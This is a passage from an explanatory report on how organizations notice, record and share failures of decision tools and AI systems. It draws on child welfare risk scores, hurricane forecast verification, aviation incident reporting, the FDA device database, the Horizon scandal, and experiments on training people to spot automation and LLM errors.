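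Workers could send comments to the people who maintained the tool. A supervisor who overruled a mandatory investigation had to write down the reason, which the developers intended partly as feedback on bad scores. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they rarely received a useful reply. Some said the replies merely explained why the score was right, and they had stopped commenting.

They also believed that an analytics team was watching how often they overruled the tool, and they sometimes accepted a score they disagreed with to avoid criticism. Managers have good reasons to monitor overrides, since staff who ignore a useful tool may make worse decisions. But overrides are also one of the few signs of a tool's errors that an organization records automatically. If the organization pressures staff to override less, it will have fewer of these signs to learn from, and it may mistake the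 lower override rate for proof that the tool has improved.

### Explaining a tool without inviting manipulation

Screeners enter some of the information the tool uses, such as the allegations and the people involved. The county told its workers so little about the tool because its designers feared that screeners who knew how each entry affected the score would adjust their entries to get the result they wanted. The score would then reflect the screener's opinion while appearing to be an independent check on it.

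Keeping the details from workers did not remove the risk of manipulation. One worker interviewed avoided "[going] super crazy on allegations" so as not to raise the score unfairly. That worker was changing what they entered based on a belief about how the tool worked, which is also what someone manipulating it would do. The details were also hardly secret, since the county had posted technical reports on its website, including a list of the variables in the second version. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that the policy achieved its purpose, and found that it left workers distrustful and unsure how to use the score.

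A better compromise may be possible. A screener needs to know what the tool leaves out to recognize a bad score, but she would need to know which entries change the score, and by how much, to manipulate it. The county could therefore tell screeners that the model does not account for whether a father has seen his child in the past ten years, without publishing the weight it gives to his record. A determined screener could still exploit this by leaving the father out of the report, but she would have to falsify the record.

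Another option is to show screeners the inputs that come from county databases, which they cannot edit through the tool. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" for a family with three earlier reports would have had direct evidence of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues agree that such a display might have helped workers find the fault, but they also suggest that workers might have trusted the summary and stopped reading the original records, which would have made them more likely to follow scores that were too low. Nobody has tested which would happen at the hotline.

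### Explanations that nobody tests

Transcripts from another county show that training does not guarantee that users will understand a tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had recently introduced a similar tool, which also gave scores from 1 to 20, and had randomly chosen which teams could see them. The teams that could see the scores first reached their own view of a report and then looked at its score.

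The teams' reactions depended on whether the score matched their view:

- If it agreed with them, they accepted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a team questioning a score that supported its decision.
- If it fell in the middle of the scale, they usually ignored it as uninformative.
- If it disagreed with them, they looked for a reason why the tool might be wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to a family's past or to a single factor such as alcohol, or that it did not know the circumstances.

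The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision, and no significant link between scores and decisions overall. With at most 207 reports, though, they could have missed a modest link.

Some of the teams' explanations were probably right, since the tool relied on historical records and could not read the current report. But caseworkers often assumed it also used parents' criminal records, which it did not. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only past trouble was a drunk-driving charge, which could not have affected the score. Every caseworker had attended three hours of training that covered the tool's data sources, though some admitted they had not read the training materials.

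Such mistakes can last a long time because no score can contradict them. Users take a high score for a family with a long history as confirmation that the tool depends on history, and they attribute a high score for a family without one to something else, such as alcohol. Barbara Levitt and James March called this kind of problem superstitious learning in *Organizational Learning* (1988). It occurs when experience feels convincing but people draw the wrong connection between causes and results. Colleagues who hear a plausible explanation in one meeting may repeat it in the next, and eventually everyone accepts it as fact.

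The habit of accepting scores that match the staff's own judgment is even riskier. Suppose a fault like Allegheny's makes a dangerous family look safe, and the caller has also left out the most worrying details. The team is already leaning toward closing the case, and the low score reassures them. Such errors do the most harm, and the team is least likely to examine them. To catch some of them, an organization would have to review a random sample of cases in which the tool and the staff agreed.

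Teams could also learn more from the guessing game, with little extra effort, by writing down each guess and the reason for it before opening the score. After 50 reports, they could test their explanations by checking whether, for example, families with drunk-driving charges had higher scores than similar families without them.

Managers and outside reviewers can draw false lessons too. In Allegheny's data from the period of the fault, reports about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children with the same displayed score. A reviewer might have concluded that screeners were treating Black families more harshly. But Cheng and Chouldechova found that displayed scores were more often too high for white children, and the gap shrank to 0.2 points when they accounted for whether each score was too high or too low. The fault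 may not fully explain the gap, because after the repair there was a gap of 5.5 points among reports with the same score. That gap nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for the allegations and other details of each case.

### Learning from very few events

At the Allegheny hotline, the death of a child whose report a screener had rejected was the clearest feedback and also the rarest. An organization can't wait for enough deaths to reveal a pattern, and one death shows little about when the tool fails.

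*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes two main ways organizations can learn from very few events. An organization can examine a single event more thoroughly, by collecting many details and asking people with different points of view to interpret it. It can also learn from events that almost happened or could have happened, such as collisions that aircraft narrowly avoided. A child welfare agency could apply this to any case in which a screener overruled a very low score and the investigator then found a child in danger.

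A near miss supports opposite conclusions. When two aircraft almost collide, the event shows both that a collision is possible and that the pilots were able to prevent it. The fault in Allegheny is similarly ambiguous. De-Arteaga and colleagues see it as an argument for leaving people free to contradict a tool, because the staff limited the harm. It equally shows that skilled staff can use a faulty tool for a long time without discovering the fault. An organization that accepted only the first lesson would keep its screeners and leave its database queries unchecked.

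### How organizations forget

Organizations can also lose what they have learned. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, examines American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The yards became more productive as they built more ships, but the benefit of past experience faded quickly, and staff turnover did not seem to explain why. Building ships is very different from judging risk scores, so organizations that use risk scores may not forget at the same speed. Still, the study suggests that keeping experienced people may not be enough to keep what they know.

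Turnover is still a danger at a hotline like Allegheny's. The 11 senior screeners handled 41% of the reports that Cheng and Chouldechova studied, and they were the only full-time screeners who had done the job there without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies to find ways to preserve such screeners' knowledge when introducing these tools. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, at least four of the nine screeners they interviewed had never worked in their position without the tool.

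The interviews also suggest that the workers who stayed had begun to forget. They said they had fewer critical discussions of the tool's behavior than before and were less likely to disagree with it. They had grown used to the tool and no longer expected their comments to change anything. A new screener who learned the job by listening to colleagues would therefore have heard fewer doubts than someone who had joined a few years earlier.

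## Which ways of recording and sharing failures work?

Conversations between colleagues, like those at the Allegheny hotline, can spread a warning through an office, but they stop when people leave or lose interest. Formal routines can last longer. The most reliable ones record a tool's errors whether or not anyone notices them, as weather forecasters do by scoring every forecast. Most organizations can't score every output of a tool, so they need people to report errors. Aviation has 50 years of experience in persuading people to do this.

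A lesson about a tool has to pass through five steps before it helps anyone except the person who learned it:

| Step | What has to happen | How the lesson gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A person or an automatic comparison detects that an output was wrong | The error looks like a good answer |
| Reporting | The details reach a shared record | The user corrects the case and moves on |
| Analysis | Someone works out when the tool fails, and ideally why | The report says too little, or nobody reads it |
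| Distribution | Other users hear about it | Only the supplier or one office knows |
| Use | Users change what they check or how far they rely on the tool | They are busy, or don't believe the warning |

The losses multiply, so one bad step can ruin an otherwise good routine. If each of the five steps keeps 80% of lessons, about a third get through. If four steps keep 90% and one keeps 10%, fewer than 7% get through, and perfecting the other four would raise that only to 10%.

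### Scoring every forecast

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict where the storm's center will be and how strong its winds will be at eight times over the next five days. After the season, the Center compares these predictions with its best reconstruction of what each storm did. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and gives the results for 2025.

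This routine makes the first two steps automatic, so an error enters the record even if every forecaster missed it or was too busy to write it down. The forecast also doesn't affect the storm's path, so the Center, unlike the Allegheny hotline, finds out how every case turned out.

Several rules keep the scores fair. If forecasters issue a special update between two regular forecasts, the Center still scores the original forecast, so a later correction can't erase an error. It compares models only on occasions when all of them produced a forecast. It also scores the model output that was available when forecasters made their decision. For example, the main American weather model finishes its noon run about an hour after the Center's forecast is due, so the comparison uses the run from six hours earlier, adjusted to the storm's current position.

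The Center separates a forecast's error from its skill, which is its improvement over a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline is a model that knows how past storms behaved and what this storm has been doing, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. If the baseline does badly, the storms were probably hard to predict. In 2025, this made a large difference to how the Center's five-day forecasts of wind strength in the Atlantic looked:

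| | 2020–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the Center's forecasts | 13.6 knots | 20.4 knots |
| Average error of the baseline | 19.9 knots | 37.8 knots |
| Skill | 31.7% | 46.0% |

The forecasters' errors were 50% larger, but the storms were much harder to predict, and the forecasters improved on the baseline by more than before. An organization that tracks only a tool's error rate can similarly mistake a change in the difficulty of its cases for a change in how well the tool works. It could get a baseline by running a simple rule on the same cases.

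Averages alone would not reveal failure modes, so the report also breaks errors down by the conditions in which they occur. One of the hardest conditions is rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) within 24 hours. It accounted for about 10% of Atlantic forecasts in 2025. A model that never predicted it would be right about 90% of the time and useless when it mattered most. The Center therefore uses a score that ignores the easy cases:

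critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The model that never predicts rapid intensification scores zero. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in the comparison but still missed many cases.

The report also scores the human forecasters. Their five-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 put winds 8.8 knots too low on average. The same tables list the human and model forecasts, so anyone can check whether the forecasters improved on the models.

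### How the Hurricane Center adopted AI models

Newer AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, while traditional models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, National Hurricane Center staff and outside partners tested the AI models before using them for operational decisions. Forecasters then consulted them alongside their existing tools as they gained experience. Hogsett calls 2024 and 2025 a period of learning and building trust.

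The AI models gained influence in stages. When the 2025 season began, the Center's consensus models, which combine several models' forecasts into one, did not include any AI models. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, told FOX Weather that staff would start evaluating the AI models that year (*Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool*). Forecasters began using them in late June 2025, the Center's operations chief, Dan Brown, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026, after scoring the models for a season, the Center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus models. That was quick, since new models usually take years to refine after they are introduced (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

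While the AI models were on trial, an error in one of them could do limited damage because forecasters could compare its output with that of models whose weaknesses they already knew. Hogsett adds that AI and traditional models tend to make different kinds of errors. Disagreement between them is therefore a useful warning that forecasters could not get by running a second copy of the same model.

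DeepMind's model did very well in its first season. These are the average errors in predicting a storm's position in 2025, in nautical miles:

| Forecast length | Atlantic: official forecast | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official forecast | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
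| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model had the smaller error in eight of these ten comparisons. The five-day figures come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, but many of these were made a few hours apart for the same storm, so they are not independent and the effective samples are smaller. The comparison also leaves out the first storms of the season, when the model was not yet available.

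The Center's forecasters could often see DeepMind's forecast before they issued their own, and copying it would have reduced their errors at most forecast lengths. They had little reason to copy it then, because the scores that would have justified doing so weren't available until later. By 2026 they were available, and the model was still ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the Miami television station's hurricane specialist, Michael Lowry, gives results for the Atlantic and Pacific through September 6. At five days, DeepMind's errors in position were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecast. Its forecasts of wind strength were about as good as the official ones, and a consensus model that corrects for its members' past biases did best.

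This gap could mean that forecasters still relied on the model too little, but the Center also knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. DeepMind's forecasts can jump from one run to the next, and a public official deciding whether to evacuate a town needs a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest average error, but its predicted track swung back and forth while the Center's moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

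The published results don't show how much of the 30% comes from this preference for steady forecasts. The Center could find out by smoothing DeepMind's forecasts in the same way and scoring them. If they still beat the official forecasts, forecasters would have good reason to follow DeepMind's more closely.

DeepMind's model also did well on Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the Center. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The two main physics-based systems predicted landfall at least a day too late and too far west. But Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the season added much less evidence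 about Atlantic hurricanes than about Pacific ones.

Public scores also let outsiders check an organization's claims about its tools. Hogsett told the public that the official forecast is the most skillful and surpasses any individual model. The Center's own tables for storm position in 2025 contradict this claim for most forecast lengths, although he may have had a longer record in mind.

### A failure mode that scoring found

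Scoring revealed a failure mode in the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 the model predicted hurricanes' paths better than the European Centre's traditional model but showed no skill in predicting their strength. A single grade covering both tasks could have hidden this failure.

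Lowry says the model tended to weaken storms too quickly probably because it had learned from a reconstruction of past weather that is too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds. DeepMind's developers had avoided the problem by adding records of past hurricanes' actual strength to the training data. In August 2026, the European Centre introduced a correction that cut the error in storm strength by a factor of three when its developers applied it to forecasts from 2025. But the correction covered only the model's single forecast, not the sets of alternative forecasts that professionals prefer, so Local 10 warned its readers to remain wary of those sets.

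Here the lesson passed through every step within about a year and reached users as advice they could act on. They could trust the model's forecast of a storm's path but should expect it to underestimate the wind.

Such advice can still become less precise as it spreads. The National Hurricane Center's presentation *What the Models Are Telling Us* has a helpful chart of what each kind of model is good for, including a warning against using global physics-based models for storm strength. But it groups DeepMind's model with what appears to be the European AI model and lists both as good for track and intensity. Whoever made the chart may have had the August correction in mind or simply wanted a short list. A forecaster who relied on it could miss the most important difference between the two models.

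### What makes forecasters accept a new tool

Published scores help only if forecasters use them. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters from National Weather Service offices around the country for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. The forecasters had a median of 16 years' experience at the Service, and each looked at one of two experimental AI tools, which predicted either severe hail or storm type.

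Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information about a new tool as essential, useful or unnecessary. At least half rated knowledge of the tool's failure modes as essential, both for learning the tool and for using it on the job. They gave similar weight to knowing how its past forecasts compared with what happened and with other tools' forecasts. One forecaster said experienced colleagues build a "catalog or library in their mind" of which model does best in which weather. Another had a favorite model because he or she knew its weaknesses and could adjust for them.

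*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 others about forecasting coastal fog. Some forecasters cared less about how developers had built a tool than about how well its forecasts turned out. Calling a tool AI did not put them off, and it made some more enthusiastic.

But forecasters did not want to take the scores on trust. One told Cains and colleagues that a paper showing good results elsewhere would not be convincing without a few personal trials of the model. This is partly sensible, because a model that works well in one region may fail in another. But a few trials will usually miss an occasional failure. They can show whether a tool suits someone's work, though the scores are a much better guide to how often it fails.

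Time is another obstacle, because forecasters told the researchers that they had more information than they could look at, especially in dangerous weather. When they had time, some went back after a storm to check whether a new tool would have helped. An organization could make such reviews part of the job, so that forecasters see a model's record alongside their own experience of it. These interviews record what forecasters say persuades them, and observing how they use the tools over a season would be a better test of what does.

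### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the lesson was lost at the fourth step because, as NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, there was no system for passing such warnings on to everyone else.

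The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975 but soon decided that people would be more willing to use it if someone else received the reports. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that the FAA chose NASA because NASA was independent and had no power to punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since April 1976 and covers problems ranging from misunderstood radio messages to faulty equipment. Decision tools are only a small part of its subject, but its methods would suit them too.

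Anyone involved in aviation can send a report. In February 2026, the system received 8,846:

| Who reported | Reports |
|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 |
| Mechanics | 260 |
| Dispatchers | 233 |
| Military and others | 672 |

If people report their own mistake, the FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their license, as AVweb's *NASA Forms* explains. According to NASA ASRS, this protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional, the person reports it within ten days, and the FAA has not found them guilty of another violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify, and NASA forwards any reports of them to the authorities with the sender's name.

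These conditions give people a selfish reason to file reports that benefit everyone. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace can protect her license by describing how it happened. Staff at the Allegheny hotline had the opposite incentive, because they believed that a record of overriding the tool could bring them criticism. An employer who wanted reports about an AI reasoning aid could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reported relying on a wrong output, with similar exceptions for deliberate misconduct.

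Close calls are easier to learn from than accidents. NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an older paper, points out that close calls happen more often and that the people involved are usually alive and less afraid to explain themselves. For a decision tool, the equivalent is a wrong output that someone caught in time.

Specialists, including pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, read the reports. They are not allowed to have continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. They remove anything that could identify the sender and look for hazards that others should know about. They alert whoever has the authority to fix the more urgent ones. They sent 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control. Since 1976, they have sent about one alert for every 280 reports. Other lessons reach pilots through a monthly newsletter and a public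 database.

NASA doesn't check whether a report is true. *ASRS Database Online* describes NASA's role as informing the authorities who can investigate. NASA can therefore pass on a warning quickly, but whether anything changes depends on the organization that receives it. The anniversary newsletter says the reports contributed greatly to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary talk and tasks during critical parts of a flight, but also that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Fifty years of reporting and a steady flow of alerts are good evidence that the first four steps work, but the evidence about the last step is mostly a list of successes chosen by the system's own staff.

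### Why report counts are not error rates

A rise in reports can mean that a tool is failing more often or that people are reporting more of its failures. Suppose an office receives 40 reports about one tool and 20 about another. If staff report 10% of the first tool's failures and 2% of the second's, the first has failed 400 times and the second 1,000 times.

The FAA warns against using NASA's reports to infer trends or compare how common different problems are. Some people have never heard of the system, some groups have more reason to use it than others, and people are more likely to report a frightening event than a routine one. The reports are still very useful for identifying hazards. Calculating a rate also requires the number of flights, as the National Academies noted when NASA released data from a separate safety survey without it.

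The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a reporting program for smaller operators. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, that winter weather may have raised the earlier figures, or that members may have been reporting less. At the end of the year, in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called the decline encouraging and promised to check for "reporting fatigue." Similarly, when complaints about an AI tool fall, a manager can't tell from the count alone whether the tool is making fewer errors or people are reporting fewer of them. One way to find out is to have someone check a random sample of outputs. If the sample contains as many errors as before, people are reporting fewer of them.

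### Records that fail to change what users do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, while doctors may report voluntarily. In 2024, Handley and colleagues published a review of 429 reports about devices with AI. They judged that 108 of the events might have involved the AI, but 148 reports contained too little information to tell. Many lessons are lost when people try to analyze such reports. A report that a scanner "gave a wrong result" doesn't help another hospital unless it describes the patient, the image and the software version.

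Many errors probably never reach the database. If an AI tool misses a tumor, the doctor may miss it too, and when someone finds it months later, nobody may think of the software. A doctor who does notice the tumor has little reason to file a report, because the patient was not harmed. The FDA, like the FAA, warns that its reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when an organization records faults but doesn't tell the people affected. Horizon was accounting software, not a decision tool, but the Post Office treated its figures as proof. When the figures showed money missing from a branch, the subpostmaster who ran it had to repay the money. Hundreds of subpostmasters were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting.

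Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon, kept a Known Error Log in which its support staff recorded problems and how to deal with them. Subpostmasters could not see it. Many said the helpline had told them nobody else was having such trouble. In 2006, a Fujitsu specialist wrote that one fault had been around for years and was affecting some branches most weeks. When subpostmasters sued, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log. It became an important part of the evidence, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls.

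Someone had noticed, reported and analyzed at least some of these faults. If a subpostmaster could have searched the log for the symptoms she saw, she might have found an explanation for the missing money, or at least learned that others had the same problem. Suppliers of AI tools also keep internal lists of faults. A customer could ask to see the relevant entries before signing a contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

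Publicity and warnings have not stopped lawyers from citing cases invented by AI. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world covered the case, and many courts and bar associations issued warnings. By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin still listed more than 500 court cases involving invented material, and many more followed in 2026. People without a lawyer were responsible for a large share of these cases.

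This count is not an error rate either, because far more people now use AI to write legal documents and judges have become more alert to invented cases. It does show that publicity was not enough to prevent the problem. The failure mode is well known, and anyone with access to a legal database can easily check for it by looking up the citation. But invented citations look exactly like real ones, and checking them takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save. A law firm could make the lesson harder to ignore by requiring a second person to open every cited case before a document goes to court.

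### Everyday errors and AI incident records

Public records of AI failures mostly collect serious or newsworthy events. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, gathers cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, largely from news reports. Organizations can use it to learn about kinds of failure they had not considered. But few journalists will write about an AI reasoning aid that left an important paragraph out of a summary or made overconfident forecasts.

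The new state laws have a higher threshold. California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar events. Neither law covers a model's ordinary errors of judgment, even if thousands of users make bad decisions because of them.

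An organization that wants a record of such errors will have to keep its own. Once the outcomes are known, the 50 analysts could score their aid's forecasts automatically, as the Hurricane Center does. Summaries can't be scored against outcomes, so a colleague would have to compare some of them with the original reports. Within a few months, checking a random 20 of each week's 500 summaries would give a good estimate of how often common errors occur. But these checks would find an error that occurs once in 500 summaries only about twice a year, so the analysts would also need an easy and safe way to report the rare failures they notice.

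## How much experience can training replace?

Training can replace a person's first encounter with a failure, but usually only if it covers that particular failure. Once an organization has a record of how a tool fails, it can describe the failures to new users, show them examples, or surprise them with a staged failure during an exercise. This can save a lot of time. For instance, drivers given a short but thorough introduction to cruise control understood it better than owners did after six months of driving. How long the benefit lasts is much less clear.

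### Telling drivers about a system's limits

Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, includes an experiment on what people should hear about a system before they use it. He divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of adaptive cruise control. The correct description covered the situations the system could not handle, the idealized one left these problems out, and the overcritical one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks, using the same system.

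Participants also did a visual task while they drove. Beggiato assumed that drivers who expected trouble would do less of it, so their pace on the task showed whether they were paying attention to driving at the right moments.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers eased off the visual task when the system was near a limit |
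| Idealized | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers eased off only after they had met the limit once |
| Overcritical | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers had become less watchful for the imaginary problems by the second drive |

By the end, all three groups had similar mental models of the system, so the drivers given the idealized description eventually learned from experience what the others had read. But they were unprepared for each limit the first time they met it, and they lost trust in a system that worked as well as everyone else's. The correct description prevented both problems. It also made drivers careful at particular moments without making them suspicious of the system in general, as calibrated reliance requires.

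The imaginary problems suggest that people may stop heeding a warning about a real but rare failure. After one uneventful drive, a driver can't tell a problem that doesn't exist from one that occurs once in 500 drives. A new analyst who is warned on her first day about an error that will affect her about once a year may have stopped looking for it long before it happens.

Advance warning also seems to protect trust when a failure occurs. In another driving simulator, researchers staged a malfunction that made an automated car pull over and stop. Beforehand, they told some participants what could cause this, such as glare from the white side of a truck, and let them experience it during practice. On a seven-point scale, trust among the 11 people without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13 after the malfunction, then recovered to 5.55. Among the 12 people who had prepared, trust hardly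 changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67. The groups were very small, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the explanation and the practice.

Someone who already knows when a tool fails has no reason to trust it less in general after it fails as she expected. Stable trust after the malfunction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people learned nothing from it.

General warnings are much less useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice false information from AI systems. Of the measures it covers, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses. A general warning, like an average error rate, doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

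### Letting a failure catch people

An exercise can show people a failure instead of describing it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a version of the simulated spacecraft life-support system from the experiments described earlier. The aid was meant to raise an alarm when something broke and diagnose the fault. The researchers warned all the engineering students who took part that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers told them what they had missed.

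The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and 13th, and it misdiagnosed the last one. These are the results for the 23 students who followed the instructions:

| | Warned and trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
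| Students who overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Share of the necessary data opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The staged failures made a large difference to how students handled the first fault without an alarm. The percentages correspond to two of 11 trained students and eight of ten others, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second such fault, the students who had only received a warning had almost caught up. They had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the exercise. The comparison involves only about 20 people. It also doesn't show how long either lesson would last, because both faults occurred in the same session.

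Training that spares people one failure can still be very valuable, because in a child welfare office or on a highway, the first failure may injure someone. If a failure is harmless and frequent, an organization could reasonably let people discover it at work.

### Does rehearsing one failure help with others?

The trained students had learned to watch for missed alarms, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully. In an earlier experiment with 24 people, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper staged wrong diagnoses instead. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, those participants then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. Each exercise improved the kind of checking needed to catch the type of failure it included.

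Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable because people can then distrust one function of a tool without distrusting the rest. It also makes training more expensive, since an organization has to stage a failure of every function it wants people to check.

Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in an earlier experiment that staged wrong diagnoses, compared with about 75% in a later one that staged missed alarms. Training can't explain all of this gap, because half of the participants in each experiment had received only a warning. If three-quarters of that half had followed the wrong diagnosis in the earlier experiment, the total would have been above 21% from them alone. The two tests must have differed in some other way that affected the results.

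A later experiment raises the possibility that rehearsing one failure leaves people more exposed to another. Researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automation worked perfectly for some, missed faults for others, and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults relied very heavily on the automation when it misdiagnosed a fault. They may have concluded that detecting faults was its only weakness. If so, instructors should tell trainees that an exercise covers only some of a tool's failures.

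More failures in training do not necessarily help either. In another experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with automation that was always right or right half the time, then worked with automation that was always right or right 60% of the time. Their training had no strong effect on their performance or complacency. People became complacent when the system they used after training was highly reliable. A tool that fails half the time may also be poor preparation for one that rarely fails, because users can notice frequent failures without looking for them.

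Staged failures clearly reduced some errors from automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid recommends or overlook what it misses. But even after two staged misses and feedback on both, about one student in five overlooked the next miss. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." This fits the evidence well if it means that training cannot eliminate the bias, but it is too pessimistic if it means that training has no effect.

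### Teaching people where a language model fails

Engineers can list many of cruise control's limits because they know what its sensors can't detect. They have no comparable list for a language model, so someone has to find patterns in its errors before anyone can teach them.

Mozannar and others tried to automate this in 2023. Their software grouped cases in which people or the AI did better and wrote a description of each group for users to study. People became more accurate at classifying certain images with help from an image-recognition model, but not at answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. That year, Cabrera and others had more success with descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, these descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task.

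Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam-question experiment had failed. They began by asking whether the model's errors followed any patterns worth teaching, and used two measures to decide:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all of the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

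In the 100-case example at the beginning, the risky type of case contains all ten errors, so its coverage is 100%. The tool gets ten of these cases wrong and ten right, so the error ratio is 1. Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong in at least a third of the matching cases.

They found such patterns, so a lack of them could not explain the failure. But on a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns that together covered 37.6% of its errors, while the later, more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. A user who checked every problem that fit GPT-4o's pattern would still miss almost nine in ten of its errors. Both models are now old, and sorting the problems differently might reveal better patterns. But if errors generally become more scattered as models improve, lists of weak subjects will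 cover a shrinking share of them.

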